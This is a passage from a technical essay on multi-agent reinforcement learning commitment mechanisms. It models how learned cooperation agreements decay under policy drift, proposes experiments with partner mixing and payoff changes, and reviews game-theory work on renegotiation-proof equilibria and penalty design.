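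The bonus alone can't push cooperation past 50%, the point at which an agent gains by rejecting the plan and defecting. Other kinds of training could, for example if the same network also learns to cooperate without agreements in other situations. The threshold is also lower in some games. If defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff of 1 instead of 0, an agent would gain by rejecting the plan once cooperation passed one third, and drift towards random behaviour would be enough to take it there.

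Suppose Agent 2's fallback cooperation has risen to z = 0.8, while Agent 1 still defects without an agreement. Agent 1 now gets −0.4 by rejecting cooperation and −1 by accepting it, so it starts to reject it. Votes then fail, and Agent 2 learns from these failures to defect again.

The replicator equation from the previous section gives a simple model of what happens next. Let q be the probability that Agent 1 accepts, and assume that Agent 2 always accepts and both keep proposing cooperation. Then

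dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2z)

dz/dt = −z(1 − z)(1 − q).

The equations imply that q × z(1 − z) stays constant, where q is the probability that Agent 1 accepts. If Agent 1 accepts 99% of the time when z starts at 0.8, its acceptance falls to 63% when z reaches 0.5 and returns to 99% when z reaches 0.2. A larger drift causes a deeper breakdown but restores a stronger threat. If z starts at 0.95, acceptance falls to 19% and recovers when z reaches 0.05.

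So in this model, renewed training restores the threat but doesn't produce cycles by itself, because z can only fall. Cycles would need a continuing source of drift, and would then consist of long periods of agreement interrupted by short breakdowns. Recovery could also fail if Agent 1 learned to reject much faster than Agent 2 learned to defect. Agent 1 might then almost stop accepting, and so rarely discover that agreement had become worthwhile again.

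Agreeing stays worthwhile if both agents' fallback policies drift equally, as it does early in training when both learn at the same pace. The commitment is at risk when one agent's fallback policy drifts while the other agent remains ready to defect.

DCL may behave differently from the model because its agents compare each plan with an estimate of the fallback, even when the vote succeeds. Agent 1 could start rejecting plans before any vote fails if the estimates are accurate, but it might not detect the drift if they are out of date.

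### An experiment to detect the decay

A researcher could start with a trained DCL pair and reset Agent 2's fallback cooperation to 20%, 50%, 80% or 95%, leaving everything else unchanged. They would then resume training for another 10,000 iterations, with and without a small exploration bonus and with at least 20 random seeds per setting, recording votes, fallback probabilities and returns throughout.

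A single drop in acceptance followed by recovery would mean that training restores the threat. Repeated drops would mean cycles, and if they occurred only with the bonus, the bonus would be the likely cause. If the agents never returned to agreement, they would have moved to the equilibrium in which both defect. No drop at 80% or 95% would suggest that Agent 1 had not discovered the opportunity.

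One more version should test a remedy in which the environment cancels 1% of accepted plans at random, so that agents keep practising what they do without an agreement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this would reduce each agent's average payoff by only 0.01. With a bonus of 0.001, the cancellations should keep fallback cooperation far below 1%.

### Changing partners

Agents trained together may rely on habits that other partners don't share. To test for this, a designer can train several groups separately and then mix their members without further training.

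The Prisoner's Dilemma is a weak setting for this test, because every successful DCL agent learns to propose cooperation. The game in which agents take turns yielding would be more informative, because some pairs may learn that Agent 1 yields first and others that Agent 2 does. If both habits are equally common, half of all mixed pairs would propose incompatible plans, and neither agent in those pairs would gain anything.

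Mixing could also disrupt the public goods game with five agents. Suppose each trained group has one free rider, which could be any member, and agents keep their roles. If a designer forms new groups by drawing each member from a different trained group, 26% of the new groups will have two or more free riders, and their contributors would reject the plan. A third of the new groups would have no free rider and do better than before, but average welfare would still fall from 2.0 to about 1.6.

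Training with varied partners may help a learned commitment last. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by training against a mixture of learning agents and simple fixed strategies. Piche and colleagues trained their agents against earlier versions of themselves, which prevented a collapse into greedy play in one of their three games. However, two of their eight training runs still ended in greedy play, which a designer who tested only the best run would miss.

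### Changing payoffs

An agreement should end when it stops being worthwhile. Suppose the payoffs change so that mutual cooperation gives each agent −2.5, while mutual defection still gives each −2. The agents should start rejecting the plan to cooperate. DCL agents whose training has stopped can't do this in the one-state Prisoner's Dilemma, because they observe only the state, which contains no information about payoffs. The designer has to either add that information to what the agents observe or resume training. In either case, the designer should then count how many harmful plans the agents accept before they adjust.

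The opposite change, raising the gain from defecting against a cooperator, tests whether agents abandon agreements too easily. An enforced plan is worth as much as before, and agents that would both defect without it should still accept it. But a smaller drift in the fallback policies would now make rejection profitable.

A designer can't infer from payoffs alone that cooperation will survive further training, even when the margin between cooperating and defecting is large. Hao and colleagues compared three versions of their trading game. When corrections to estimates could change the shared network, cooperation failed in 60 of 100 runs in the version with the largest margin and 45 of 100 in the version with the smallest. The versions also differed in other ways, so these results don't show that larger margins do harm.

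### Allowing renegotiation

Some agreements depend on a threat that would hurt everyone if carried out. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents might agree that any defection leads to permanent mutual defection. Once one of them has defected, carrying out the threat gives each −2 per round, while forgiving gives each −1. Both would prefer to forgive, and if they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters anyone.

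*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) uses this reasoning to define a stricter kind of equilibrium. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the play it prescribes after one history is never worse for every player than the play it prescribes after another. An agreement to cooperate that punishes cheating with permanent mutual defection fails this test, because once the punishment begins, both players would rather restart the agreement.

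Cooperation can survive with a different punishment, which Farrell and Maskin also use. After Agent 1 defects, it must cooperate for one round while Agent 2 defects. Agent 1 gets −3 and Agent 2 gets 0 in that round, and then both cooperate again. Agent 2 prefers this to immediate forgiveness, so it has no reason to cancel the punishment. Agent 1 gains 1 by defecting and then loses 2 in the next round, so it is better off cooperating if the chance of another round is at least one half. Under the same condition, it is also better off accepting the punishment, because refusing gains it 1 but starts the punishment again.

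In general, there must be a punishment for each player that leaves that player worse off than under the agreement, however it responds, and gives the other player at least as much as the agreement does. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects an error in Farrell and Maskin's original proof by making the conditions slightly stricter. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that almost every two-player game has an efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Renegotiation-proofness may still restrict how the players share the gains. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two competing firms can keep prices at the monopoly level only if each gets almost a third of the profit or more.

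Researchers disagree about whether every lasting agreement must meet this requirement. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) describes it as a widely accepted minimum. But *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014) models the offer to renegotiate as a move in the game and finds that some agreements last without meeting it. A punishment that hurts both players can survive if a player who offers to cancel it ends up worse off and a player who refuses the offer is rewarded. This model is closer to a system with formal proposals and votes, but it requires agents to remember who offered what, and DCL agents respond only to the current state and proposal.

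The threat in the Markov commitment game also hurts both agents, since a failed vote leads to mutual defection. It holds because the rules require the agents to act before they can vote again. A second vote could rescue a failed agreement, but it would also let Agent 1 propose to defect first and, if Agent 2 refuses, agree to cooperate in the second vote. If Agent 2 mistakenly accepts exploitative plans with probability e, Agent 1 gets −1 + e on average, compared with −1 from proposing cooperation at the start. Agent 1 therefore gains from trying to exploit Agent 2 whenever e is above zero, whereas with a single vote it gains only if e exceeds one half.

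Penalties can fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent gains 1 by breaking an agreement, and the environment then takes 1.5 from it as a penalty and destroys the money. If the agents can cancel penalties by mutual consent, the offender can pay its partner 0.5 to cancel this one. Both are better off than under the full penalty, and the offender still gains 0.5 from defecting. If the partner receives the penalty instead, it has no reason to accept less than 1.5. A designer who lets agents cancel penalties should therefore give the money to the injured party, and then check whether agents still break their agreements after further training.
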